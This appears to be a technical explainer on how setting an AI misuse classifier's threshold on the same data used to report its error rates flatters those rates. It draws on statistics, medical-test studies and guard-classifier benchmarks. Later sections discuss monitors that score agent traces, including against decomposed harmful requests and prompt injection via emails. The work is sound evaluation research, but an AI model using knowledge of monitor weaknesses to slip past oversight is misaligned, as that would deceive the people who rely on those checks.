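# Reporting the error rates of an AI safety classifier whose threshold was chosen on the same data

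## Thresholds, error rates and the question of reused data

A misuse classifier automatically reads what people send to an AI model, and often the model's replies, and flags what looks like an attempt to do harm. Developers also call it a guardrail, a safeguard or a refusal classifier. Its two error rates are how often it stops harmless requests and how often it lets harmful ones through. Both depend on the cut-off for flagging. If the developer chooses that cut-off and computes the published error rates on the same prompts, the rates can look better than those users will experience.

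Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes small classifiers that run alongside the company's model Claude Fable 5. When one of them flags a biology question, the system passes the question to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Opus 5 has its own classifiers, which run on every request and cover memory, web search results and files as well as the typed message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Small error rates matter at that volume. If classifiers wrongly flag 1% of a million harmless requests, 10,000 requests get a weaker answer or none.

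### How a score becomes a decision

A classifier gives each item a score and flags the item if the score is above a threshold. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter built for speed, sets out the arithmetic for a simple case. A language model first turns the prompt into a list of numbers x that represents its meaning. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, sums the results and adds a constant, z = w·x + b. It then converts z to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A large positive z gives a p close to 1, which indicates a harmful prompt. Training determines w and b but not the threshold, which is chosen afterwards.

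Lowering the threshold can only add items to the flagged set, since everything above the old threshold is also above the new one. Some of the added items will be harmful prompts the classifier used to miss, and others will be harmless prompts it used to leave unflagged. So the number of misses can only fall or stay the same, and the number of false alarms can only rise or stay the same. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

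Three rates express this:

- The **false-positive rate (FPR)** is the share of benign items that the classifier flags: 6 flags among 100 benign prompts make an FPR of 6%.
- The **false-negative rate (FNR)** is the share of harmful items that it does not flag: 14 misses among 100 harmful prompts make an FNR of 14%.
- **Recall** is one minus the FNR, here 86%.

Those figures come from a real classifier. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three guard classifiers on top of the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each on 100 harmful and 100 benign texts at two thresholds. One threshold was meant to balance the two kinds of error, and the other was the lowest score of any harmful text in the set, so that every harmful text was caught. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

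| Guard classifier | Threshold | Harmful texts caught, of 100 | Benign texts flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

For BERT, catching the last 14 harmful texts adds 53 false alarms. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same because its scores separate harmful from harmless texts almost completely. The number of false alarms added by catching more harmful texts depends on the classifier, and only a better classifier can improve both error rates at once.

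Anthropic has used both remedies. For the launch of Fable 5, it set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, accepting more false positives in exchange for fewer misses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this "safety margin" as larger than in any earlier launch. Two months later, Anthropic cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its own tests by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, which changes the scores themselves.

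### A developer with 2,300 prompts

For example, a developer might have a frozen classifier, meaning that its training is over and only the threshold is still to be chosen. The developer has 2,000 benign prompts and 300 harmful ones, none of them from the training data, and has decided that the classifier may flag at most 1% of benign prompts, or 20 of these 2,000. Lower thresholds catch more harmful prompts, so the developer chooses the lowest one that flags at most 20 benign prompts.

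The developer sorts the 2,000 benign scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the 21st. If no scores tie, exactly 20 lie above it. Suppose 240 of the 300 harmful prompts also score above it. The developer then reports an FPR of 1.0%, an FNR of 20% and a recall of 80%.

The selection rule is the procedure used to set the threshold from the data. It always returns the same threshold for the same scores, but it would return a slightly different one for a different set of 2,300 prompts.

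### Three kinds of selection rule

The developer's rule caps the FPR, so it sets the threshold from the benign scores alone. A cap suits products for which someone has decided how many false positives users will tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of their jailbreak classifiers so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The paper's final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

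A threshold that caps false alarms on one kind of benign prompt may not keep them under that cap on another. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares detectors that read a model's internal activations with the model's own refusals, at an equal rate of false alarms. When the threshold was set on benign prompts containing alarming words, one detector flagged 59% of the benign prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the model itself refused 4% of them.

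A second family of rules chooses the threshold with the best combined score. One such score is Youden's index, which comes from medical testing and equals recall minus FPR. For the developer's threshold it is 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, a comparison of cut-offs for mental-health questionnaires, points out that maximising the index treats the two rates as equally important. That is a strong assumption for a misuse classifier. Few developers of a consumer product would agree that raising the FPR from 1% to 5% is an improvement whenever recall rises by more than four points, as the index implies.

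F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. It is twice the number of harmful prompts caught, divided by that same figure plus the number of false alarms and misses. For the developer, this gives (2 × 240)/(2 × 240 + 20 + 60) = 0.86. Unlike Youden's index, F1 depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts in the data. With 20,000 benign prompts instead of 2,000, the same classifier at the same threshold and FPR would produce 200 false alarms, and F1 would drop to 0.65. The threshold with the best F1 may also be the wrong one for the product. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a best F1 of 0.971 at a threshold of 0.60, and warns that such a threshold does not necessarily minimise harmful answers at an acceptable rate of refusals for benign prompts.

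A developer can make this preference explicit by weighting the errors. One who considers a miss as bad as ten false alarms would look for the threshold that minimizes ten times the number of misses plus the number of false alarms. At the present threshold, with 60 misses and 20 false alarms, the weighted error is 10 × 60 + 20 = 620.

The third option is to keep a default threshold, usually 0.5. The machine-learning library scikit-learn applies this default to classifiers that output probabilities, but its guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* calls such defaults "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". In the guide's example of an insurance company, the best threshold for the business was around 0.02.

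The measured performance of guard models can also depend on the threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a human-checked benchmark of safe and harmful prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and varies the threshold for three models. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, both trained specifically as guards, F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so results at the customary 0.5 understated how well they could perform. Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose model, was barely affected by the threshold and tended to flag too much at every setting.

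There are good reasons to tune a threshold, since the best one does not carry over reliably from one dataset to the next. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tried every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 for a lightweight classifier and kept the one with the highest F1. That threshold was 0.18 on a dataset of personal information and 0.68 on the combined data. Published thresholds are not a safe substitute for tuning. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) re-examined a set of hate-speech detectors and found a best threshold far below the previously reported one for one detector and far above it for another. For some detectors, F1 was nearly flat over a wide range of thresholds, while others lost performance sharply outside a narrow band.

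### Using the same prompts twice

Choosing a threshold and measuring error rates both require labelled data. Labelled harmful prompts are scarce, so researchers may use one set for both. Kezins and colleagues did this with their 200 texts. The best F1 in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* is likewise the highest value across thresholds on all 970 prompts used to compute it, and the peak near 0.1 in *SEA-SafeguardBench* was also found on the benchmark's own data. This reuse does little to weaken the argument against 0.5, but a peak F1 depends on a threshold chosen from the results, so it isn't directly comparable with the F1 at a threshold fixed beforehand.

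A **same-data rate** is an error rate measured on the same items used to choose the threshold. The developer's 1.0% is a same-data rate because it comes from 20 flags among the 2,000 benign prompts used to choose the threshold. The **true rate** is the rate the chosen threshold would have on unlimited new items from the same source. The developer cannot observe the true FPR, which could be, for example, 0.9% (900 flags per 100,000 new benign prompts) or 1.2% (1,200 flags per 100,000).

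To talk about the gap one has to imagine the developer repeating the whole exercise with fresh prompts each time. Suppose three repetitions gave same-data FNRs of 16%, 18% and 20%, and the three chosen thresholds had true FNRs of 19%, 20% and 21%. (The figures are invented and serve only for the arithmetic.)

- **Optimism** is the average amount by which the same-data rate looks better than the true rate. The gaps are 3, 2 and 1 points, so the optimism is 2 points.
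- **Bias** is the average of the estimate minus the true value, here −2 points. For an error rate, optimism is bias with the sign reversed.
- **Variance** is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. That average is 18%, so the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7 squared points.
- The **standard error** is the square root of the variance, here about 1.6 points, and gives the typical size of the chance error in a single estimate.

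More repetitions would reduce the variance by averaging out chance error, but the 2 points of optimism are bias and would remain.

If the threshold was fixed in advance, the standard error of a measured rate can be calculated without repeating the test. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of new, independent items. This gives 0.22 percentage points for a true FPR of 1% and 2,000 benign prompts, and 2.3 points for a true FNR of 20% and 300 harmful prompts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used standard errors of this type for its 95% error bars, which extend about two standard errors either side of the measured rate. For the developer's FNR, such a bar would run from roughly 15.5% to 24.5%, before accounting for any effect of reusing the data.

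The standard way to avoid reuse is to divide the prompts into a **calibration set**, used to choose the threshold, and a separate **test set**, used only to measure the error rates. The developer might put 1,000 benign and 150 harmful prompts in each, choose the lowest threshold that flags at most 10 benign prompts in the calibration set, and then count errors in the test set. *FlexGuard* (2026), a moderation model that scores risk from 0 to 100, offers something similar, with either a default threshold of 40 or the threshold that gives the best F1 on a small labelled set from the deployment. The test set stays separate only if the developer doesn't change the threshold after seeing the test results. Otherwise, as scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* puts it, knowledge about the test set can "leak" into the model. According to the same guide, dividing the data also makes each part smaller, and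 the results can depend on which items end up in which part.

**Cross-validation** lets the developer use every prompt both to choose thresholds and to test them. The developer could divide the prompts at random into five folds, each with 400 benign and 60 harmful prompts. In the first round, the developer chooses a threshold on four of the folds, where the 1% cap allows 16 flags among 1,600 benign prompts, and counts the errors on the fifth. Four more rounds repeat this with each of the other folds as the test set. Each of the 2,300 prompts is then tested once, against a threshold chosen without it. But the five rounds produce five slightly different thresholds, and the developer ships a sixth, chosen on all the prompts.

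All of this requires the developer to give up either data or simplicity, and the report with its "FPR 1.0%" is already written. The developer needs to know whether 1.0% is lower than the true false positive rate and, if so, by how much and what to report instead.

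## Why choosing the threshold on the evaluation data flatters the rates

The developer's FPR of 1.0% is slightly too low on average. If the developer repeated the process many times with fresh prompts, the chosen thresholds would have an average true FPR of 1.05%. The FNR of 20% has no such bias, because the selection rule does not use the harmful prompts. The bias depends on the selection rule, and some rules understate the error rates much more.

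### A cap on false positives

Suppose the developer sets the threshold and then draws one more benign prompt from the same source. If all the benign prompts are independent draws and no two scores tie, the new prompt is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined ranking. The classifier flags it if it scores above the prompt that ranked 21st among the original 2,000, which puts it in one of the top 21 places. The chance of that is 21/2,001, or 1.05%.

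In general, a threshold at the (m+1)-th highest of n benign scores flags m of them. The same-data FPR is m/n, and the expected true FPR is (m+1)/(n+1). The optimism is the difference, (1 − m/n)/(n + 1), which is close to 1/n when the cap is low. Relative to the reported rate, it is about 1/m, so it shrinks as the cap allows more flags. With 20 flags, the true rate is on average about 5% higher than the reported rate, and with 2 flags, about 50% higher. Under the 0.1% cap that Cunningham and colleagues used for their jailbreak classifiers, 2,000 benign prompts would allow only 2 flags, and the expected true rate would be 0.15%.

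The bias comes from choosing the *lowest* permissible threshold. Any threshold between the 20th and 21st highest scores flags the same 20 prompts. The lowest one sits at the bottom of that gap, so it also flags any new prompts that score within the gap, where none of the old ones did. A threshold just under the 20th score would have an expected true FPR of 20/2,001, or 0.9995%.

We learn little from an average about the one threshold the developer will ship. We can get the full distribution by replacing each benign score with the share of all benign items that score higher. A random benign item has a 5% chance of being in the top 5%, and so of having a share below 0.05. The same is true for every other percentage, so the shares are uniform between 0 and 1 however the scores are distributed. A threshold placed at an item's score has a true FPR equal to that item's share. The developer's true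 FPR is therefore the 21st smallest of 2,000 independent uniform numbers.

For that number to equal some value p, m of the shares must lie below p, one must lie at p, and the other n − m − 1 must lie above it. The probability density is then proportional to p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m − 1), which is the Beta(m+1, n−m) distribution. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the same result for the false-positive rate of outlier detectors, and *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) contains a short proof along these lines. The distribution has mean μ = (m+1)/(n+1) and variance μ(1 − μ)/(n + 2).

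For a 1% cap, the distribution gives these figures:

| Benign prompts | Flags allowed | Expected true FPR | Standard deviation of the true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1.49% | 0.85 points | 68% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1.05% | 0.23 points | 56% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 1.005% | 0.07 points | 52% |

The last column follows from a count of high-scoring prompts. The developer's true FPR exceeds 1% exactly when at most 20 of the 2,000 prompts belong to the highest-scoring 1% of all benign items. The expected number is 20, and the chance of getting 20 or fewer is about 56%. In the other 44% of cases, the reported 1.0% overstates the true FPR.

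For this developer, chance matters much more than bias, because the standard deviation is more than four times the optimism. The true FPR lies between about 0.65% and 1.54% 95% of the time. Bates and colleagues similarly note that with 1,600 benign items and a 1% target, a true rate above 1.5% is still quite possible. They also show that if you multiply the number of items by the target rate, the relative spread shrinks roughly with the square root of the product. That product is the number of allowed flags, which is 20 here, so the relative spread is about 1/√20, or 22%.

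Much of this theory comes from conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds on held-out scores to guarantee an error rate. The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes the rate a practitioner ends up with as a single draw from a Beta distribution. One of its examples has 30 calibration scores and a threshold at the 28th lowest, so two scores lie above it. The expected error rate is 3/31, or 9.7%, but the true rate has a 15% chance of exceeding 15% and a 4% chance of exceeding 20%.

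The same-data FPR also carries no information about the classifier, because the data determine only where the threshold goes and the reported rate just repeats the cap. With 2,000 untied benign scores, the rule flags 20 benign prompts whatever the classifier is like, so a classifier that scored prompts at random would get the same "FPR 1.0%".

This is easiest to see when the cap is zero. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audits systems that look for intruders in records of a computer's process and file activity. A common rule in these systems is to raise an alert on anything that scores above the highest benign score in a validation period. The same-data FPR is then zero by construction, but the expected true FPR is 1/(N+1) for N validation scores. The true FPR therefore depends on the amount of validation data. When Moon and colleagues kept only part of one detector's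 validation day, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, although neither the detector nor its test scores changed.

Both assumptions can fail. Ties are common when a classifier gives rounded scores, and the rule may then have to stop short of 20 flags because lowering the threshold further would flag a whole block of tied prompts at once. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, even with ties, the chance that the FPR exceeds any given value is no larger than the Beta distribution implies. Dependence is more serious. If the developer wrote the benign prompts by varying a few dozen templates, 2,000 prompts contain less information than 2,000 independent ones would, and Ramos and colleagues show that dependence among calibration scores changes the distribution itself.

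### The miss rate under the same cap

The threshold depends only on the benign scores, so the 300 harmful prompts are fresh data for estimating the FNR. Each prompt's chance of being missed is the true FNR at that threshold, so the expected share of misses among the 300 is also the true FNR. The measured 20% therefore has no downward bias, only the ordinary standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

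The measured recall is a fair estimate for the threshold the developer has, whatever that threshold's true FPR. But a report of "80% recall at 1% FPR" can still mislead, because the recall may belong to a different FPR. If the threshold is too low and its true FPR is 1.4%, then 80% is a fair estimate of recall at 1.4% FPR, and recall at a true 1% FPR would be lower.

Kezins and colleagues set their catch-all thresholds at the lowest harmful score, so these thresholds depended only on the harmful texts. If both sets were independent samples, the 59% of benign texts that the BERT guard flagged is an unbiased estimate of its false positive rate at that threshold. The perfect recall is biased upward, because a new harmful text would have a 1/101 chance, or about 1%, of scoring below the lowest of 100 others and being missed.

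A developer can lose this protection without noticing. Suppose the developer tries caps of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, looks at the recall for each, and settles on 1% because recall jumps there. Part of that jump may be luck. The harmful prompts have now helped to choose the threshold, even though the written rule mentions only benign prompts.

### Choosing the best combined score

Rules that maximise a combined score, such as Youden's index, use both kinds of prompt from the start. Write J(t) for the true index at threshold t, and Ĵ(t) for the index measured on the developer's data. For any threshold fixed in advance, Ĵ(t) is right on average. Let t* be the threshold with the best true index, and t̂ the one with the best measured index, which is the one the developer picks. Then, with E for the average over repeated datasets:

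E[Ĵ(t̂)] ≥ J(t*) ≥ E[J(t̂)]

The first inequality holds because t̂ has the highest measured index in every dataset, so Ĵ(t̂) is at least Ĵ(t*). Averaging over datasets keeps that order, and the average of Ĵ(t*) is J(t*). The second inequality holds because no threshold has a better true index than t*. The optimism is the difference between the reported figure on the left and the performance users get on the right, so it is the sum of the two gaps.

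In an invented example, threshold A has a true index of 0.70 and threshold B has a true index of 0.69. Each measurement is independently either 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low, with equal probability.

| A measures | B measures | Developer picks | Reported index | True index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.71 | A | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.72 | 0.67 | A | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.68 | 0.71 | B | 0.71 | 0.69 |
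| 0.68 | 0.67 | A | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The reported index averages 0.7075, while the true index of the chosen threshold averages 0.6975, so the reported index is too high by 0.01 on average. The best true index available was 0.70, so 0.0075 of the excess comes from lucky measurements and 0.0025 from sometimes picking the worse threshold. In the last row the reported index is too low, which can happen in any single dataset.

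Operations researchers call this the optimizer's curse. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish the same two comparisons, one with the true optimum and one with the true performance of the chosen solution. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The argument also applies, with the signs reversed, to a rule that minimises a weighted count of misses and false alarms. It holds only approximately for F1, because F1 is a ratio and its measured value is slightly off on average even at a fixed threshold.

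The winner's curse gets worse as the number of options grows. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no policy could beat random assignment. The standard evaluation method nevertheless reported employment gains of around 60%. They also show that splitting the data does not cure the problem, because nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in another city. A model has to estimate that outcome, and the optimiser selects policies that look good because of the model's errors. This difficulty does not arise with a frozen classifier and labelled prompts, because each prompt's score shows whether any given threshold would flag it.

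### A worthless classifier

Suppose a classifier's scores are unrelated to harm. At every threshold, it flags harmful and benign items at the same rate, so its true Youden index is always 0. A developer tests it on 100 benign and 100 harmful items and reports the highest index found at any threshold.

Suppose we sort the 200 items from the highest score to the lowest and lower the threshold past them one at a time. Each harmful item raises recall by one percentage point and the measured index by 0.01, while each benign item raises the FPR by one percentage point and lowers the index by 0.01. The index starts at 0, when the classifier flags nothing, and returns to 0 when it flags everything. In between it moves up and down at random, since every order of the 200 items is equally likely. The developer reports the highest value the index reaches, which can't be below 0 and is usually well above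 it.

Statisticians know this highest point under another name. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, notes that the largest value of the index over all thresholds is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For measured scores the match is with the one-sided version, as *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) explains. In large samples from identical distributions its average is

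0.627 × √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of benign and harmful items. The constant is √(π/8). For 100 of each, the formula gives 0.089. An exact count over all possible orders gives 0.084, because the formula ignores the fact that the walk moves in steps. So a classifier with no ability at all earns a best index of 0.08 or 0.09 on average, and in more than a third of datasets it earns 0.10 or more.

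With the running example's 2,000 benign and 300 harmful prompts, the average would be about 0.039. Most of that comes from the harmful prompts. Adding 18,000 benign prompts would reduce it only to 0.036, while adding 300 harmful ones would reduce it to 0.029.

With a cap on the FPR, the developer would have reported an FPR of 1% and a recall of about 1%, which would have immediately shown that this classifier was no better than chance.

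### Better classifiers and more data

Choosing the threshold on the evaluation data flatters the error rates of a worthless classifier most, because all its thresholds have equally good true performance and chance alone determines which one looks best. With a useful classifier, most thresholds are clearly bad, so chance affects only the choice among those near the best one.

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. If the threshold moves a small distance d from the true best, the true index falls by an amount proportional to d², assuming the peak is smooth. The chance error in the measured difference between the two thresholds comes only from the prompts that score between them. With n prompts, their number is proportional to nd, so the error has a typical size proportional to √(d/n). Chance can outweigh the true loss only while d² is smaller than that, or for d up to about n^(−1/3).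 The optimism is then proportional to n^(−2/3), so four times as much data cuts it by a factor of about 2.5, compared with a factor of 2 for the worthless classifier. A classifier that separates the two kinds of prompt well also has few scores near the best threshold, which makes the chance error smaller.

Yuan, Li and Wu (2020), in *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point*, found the same upward bias in simulations. They drew scores from known distributions 1,000 times and compared the best measured index with the best true one. With 100 items of each kind, the measured index was too high by about 0.053 when the true index was 0.2, by 0.042 at 0.4, by 0.032 at 0.6 and by 0.023 at 0.8. At a true index of 0.8, going from 50 items of each kind to 200 reduced the excess from 0.036 to 0.016. These figures cover only the first of the two gaps and exclude the additional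 loss from choosing a threshold that is not quite the best.

A measured index also cannot exceed 1, so if the best true index is 0.97, the best measured one can be at most 0.03 too high. The bias never disappears in a finite sample, but *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) notes that in problems of this kind it falls steadily as the sample grows and vanishes in the limit.

### Which rate gets the flattery

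When a rule uses both kinds of prompt, the inequalities guarantee optimism in the combined score but do not determine how that optimism is divided between the FPR and the FNR.

For the worthless classifier, the sample sizes determine how the optimism is split between recall and the FPR. The rule mostly picks up chance errors in the noisier of the two, which is recall when there are 300 harmful prompts and 2,000 benign ones. Recall's share of the optimism is then (1/300)/(1/300 + 1/2,000), or 87%, so about 3.4 of the 3.9 points go to recall and 0.5 to the FPR. Most safety datasets have fewer harmful than benign prompts, so the FNR is normally the less trustworthy rate after this kind of tuning.

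In a single dataset, the error in each rate is less predictable because the chosen threshold also varies. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) treated the pooled data of 44,503 people as a population, drew thousands of small studies from it, and chose the cut-off with the best Youden index in each. The best cut-off in the population was 8. In studies where the chosen cut-off was 6 or 7, the share of healthy people correctly cleared was about 6 percentage points below the population's figure at 8. In studies where it was 9 or 10, the share was 5 to 6 points above that figure. Recall mostly moved in the opposite direction, but it was too high on average even in studies where the chosen cut-off was 8.

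Not all of that movement is optimism in this report's sense, because Levis and colleagues compared each study with the population's rates at a cut-off of 8, and a cut-off of 6 does flag more healthy people. The last finding is the clearest evidence of optimism, since a study that selects the right cut-off tends to have done so with the help of lucky data.

The same study also measured recall with the cut-off fixed beforehand at 8. Average recall across the small studies was within 0.2 points of the population's value at sample sizes of 200 and above. At 100 participants it was 0.8 points too low, a difference that chance could explain. Likewise, if a developer keeps the default threshold of 0.5, both measured rates are unbiased, even if 0.5 is a poor choice for the product.

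Using a default threshold such as 0.5 avoids this bias only if the developer would have kept it whatever the results. A developer who checks the results at 0.5, and would have tried 0.4 if they had looked bad, is also selecting on the data, because 0.5 is kept only when its results happen to look good.

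## How large the effect has been when measured

Most measurements of this effect come from medicine, where researchers have long chosen the cut-off for a test on the same patients they use to report its accuracy. This made recall look better by six or seven percentage points on average in small studies, and by one or two in larger ones. (Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and report "specificity", which is one minus the FPR.) The few measurements on AI classifiers are harder to interpret, because researchers often changed the rule for choosing the threshold along with the data.

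### Medical tests

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, simulated studies of a test whose true error rates they knew, and chose the cut-off with the best Youden index in each study. For a test with a true recall of 84% and a true FPR of 16%, studies of 40 patients typically reported a recall of about 90% and an FPR of about 10%. With 200 patients, the figures were 86% and 14%. The Youden index was therefore too high by about 0.12 with 40 patients and 0.04 with 200. This threefold reduction is close to the factor of 2.9 that the n^(−2/3) approximation predicts for five times as much data, though the published figures are too rounded for a strict test.

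Simulations have to assume a distribution for the scores, but a 2021 study of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire, resampled real people instead. The researchers treated 13,255 participants as the whole population, drew 1,000 samples of each size and chose the best cut-off in each sample. The population's best cut-off was 11. In samples of 100 people, the chosen cut-off ranged from 5 to 17, and only 30% gave 11. In samples of 1,000, it ranged from 8 to 13, and 71% gave 11. Levis and colleagues, summarising that study, reported that recall was overstated by an average of 7 percentage points in samples of 100 and 1 percentage point in samples of 1,000. The FPR was about 1 percentage point too high at every sample size.

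Levis and colleagues used the same design for their PHQ-9 study. The population's best cut-off is 8, where recall is 80.4% and the FPR is 18.0%. Of the 44,503 people, 4,541 had major depression, so a sample of 100 contained about 10 cases. The table compares the average same-data rates with the population's rates at that cut-off. The Youden column adds the two errors, and the last column gives the standard error of recall at a fixed cut-off with that many cases.

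| People per sample | Cases per sample | Recall too high by | FPR too low by | Youden index too high by | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points | 0.6 points | 7.0 points | 12 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4.9 points | −0.3 points | 4.6 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 51 | 2.2 points | 0.0 points | 2.2 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 102 | 1.8 points | −0.6 points | 1.2 points | 4 points |

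This result depends on the number of cases, because recall in the smallest samples is calculated from only 10 people. Levis and colleagues add that depressed people's scores are spread widely while other people's bunch near zero, so lowering the cut-off can raise recall a good deal while adding few false positives.

The bias in recall is roughly half a standard error at every size, so chance matters more than bias in a single study. Bias becomes the bigger problem when many such studies are pooled, because pooling averages out the chance errors but not the bias. The Youden column leaves out what users lose when a study recommends a cut-off other than 8.

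The developer has 300 harmful prompts, three times the number of cases in the largest of these samples. If the developer had chosen the threshold by maximising the Youden index instead of using a cap, and the classifier's scores overlapped about as much as the questionnaire's, the reported recall would probably be about one percentage point too high.

Most published depression studies have small samples. The 100 studies that supplied the PHQ-9 data had a median of 194 participants and 28 cases, and their best cut-offs ranged from 3 to 18. According to a review that Levis and colleagues cite, 76% of 172 studies found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one, and researchers recommended their own in 40% of those. Levis and colleagues got best cut-offs from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 people drawn from a single population, so chance alone can produce the kind of differences that researchers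 often attribute to the kind of patient. Chance may also fully explain why two small benchmarks give different best thresholds for a guard model.

### Misuse monitors under a cap

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured the effect on AI monitors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Most of the monitors are language models that read a trace, the record of an AI agent at work, and score how suspicious it looks as it unfolds. A monitor flags the trace when the score first reaches the threshold. In the main test, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests.

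Pramod and colleagues report two results for each monitor, recall and a timing score, both with the false positive rate capped at 10%. For recall, a harmful trace counts as caught if the monitor flags it at any point. For the timing score, it counts only if the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. A later flag comes too late, and an earlier one interrupts an agent that has not yet done anything wrong.

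The headline results use thresholds chosen on the same 525 benign traces that supplied the false positive rate. To measure how much better this made the monitors look, a second analysis set thresholds on a separate calibration set of 58 benign traces, at the score that about 10% of those traces reach. This was repeated with 500 random splits of the 583 benign traces.

Average recall was almost the same on the data used to choose the threshold as on separate data. The same-data figure was higher by 0.000 when the model Gemma 4 did the scoring and by 0.002 with Qwen3.6. The timing score was higher by 0.124 with Gemma 4 and 0.118 with Qwen3.6. The ranking of two monitors on the timing score also changed. On the same data, a monitor that reads the whole history and judges the agent's latest action scored 0.433, and one that sees only the latest message scored 0.334. In the repeated splits, the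 first scored 0.260 and the second 0.327.

Pramod and colleagues attribute the timing gap to the selection rule rather than to overfitting. Raising the threshold can't increase recall, so the lowest threshold the cap permits gives the best recall, and both procedures choose it. But raising the threshold can improve the timing score, because the monitor may no longer fire on an early, harmless step and may instead fire first inside the window. The headline procedure therefore chooses the threshold with the best timing score, while the repeated splits still use the lowest one permitted.

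The 500 splits cannot confirm this explanation, because they divide only the benign traces. Both procedures use the same 1,059 harmful traces to choose the best-timed threshold and to measure the timing score, so no split tests that threshold on harmful traces that weren't used to choose it. In one published split, three of twelve monitors have identical timing scores under both procedures. This fits the authors' explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the same threshold on the same harmful traces would give the same score however overfitted it was.

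A rough upper limit on the gain from luck in choosing the threshold is more informative. With 1,059 harmful traces, the timing score at a fixed threshold has a standard error of at most 0.015. The monitor that judges the latest action averages five whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so it has at most 46 different thresholds. The average gain from luck in picking the best of k thresholds is at most about the standard error times √(2 ln k), which here is 0.015 × 2.77, or about 0.04. Many of the traces come in pairs that are two versions of the same attack, and counting each pair as one item raises the limit to about 0.06. This monitor's timing score fell by 0.17, so most of the fall must come from the change of rule, and the authors' interpretation is mostly right.

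It also means that 0.12 is a poor estimate of optimism, which is the difference between the reported and true performance of the *same* threshold. A developer who cares about timing could choose the threshold for timing and would probably keep most of the higher score, but could not have the best timing and the best recall at once. At their best-timed thresholds, five of the Gemma monitors had recalls between 0.75 and 0.93, while the highest recall at the lowest permitted threshold was 0.96.

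In a second kind of attack, malicious instructions reach the agent through a tool result such as an email. For these attacks, the timing score is nearly the same as recall for monitors that judge the agent's actions, so the two rules have less room to differ. The average timing gap was below 0.01.

### Bad thresholds behind a good average

Individual thresholds can work badly even when the average recall gap is zero. In the published split, the threshold for one Qwen3.6 monitor had an FPR of 1.3% on the evaluation traces and a recall of 54%. The same monitor could reach a recall of 86% within the 10% FPR cap.

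With 58 benign traces and no ties, the true FPR would vary around 10% with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so it would seldom fall to 1.3% by chance alone. Tied scores probably contributed, since ties can leave the FPR at the chosen threshold well below the cap. Something similar happened with Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave whole-number scores. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of benign traces, which was too many, and the only remaining option, a threshold of 10, flagged none of them and caught 55% of the harmful traces.

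Across the 500 splits, the FPR on the evaluation traces averaged 10.8% to 10.9%, slightly above the cap. Pramod and colleagues also attribute this to ties, but some excess would occur even without ties. The expected true FPR is 6/59 (10.2%) if 5 of 58 calibration traces score above an untied threshold, and 7/59 (11.9%) if 6 do.

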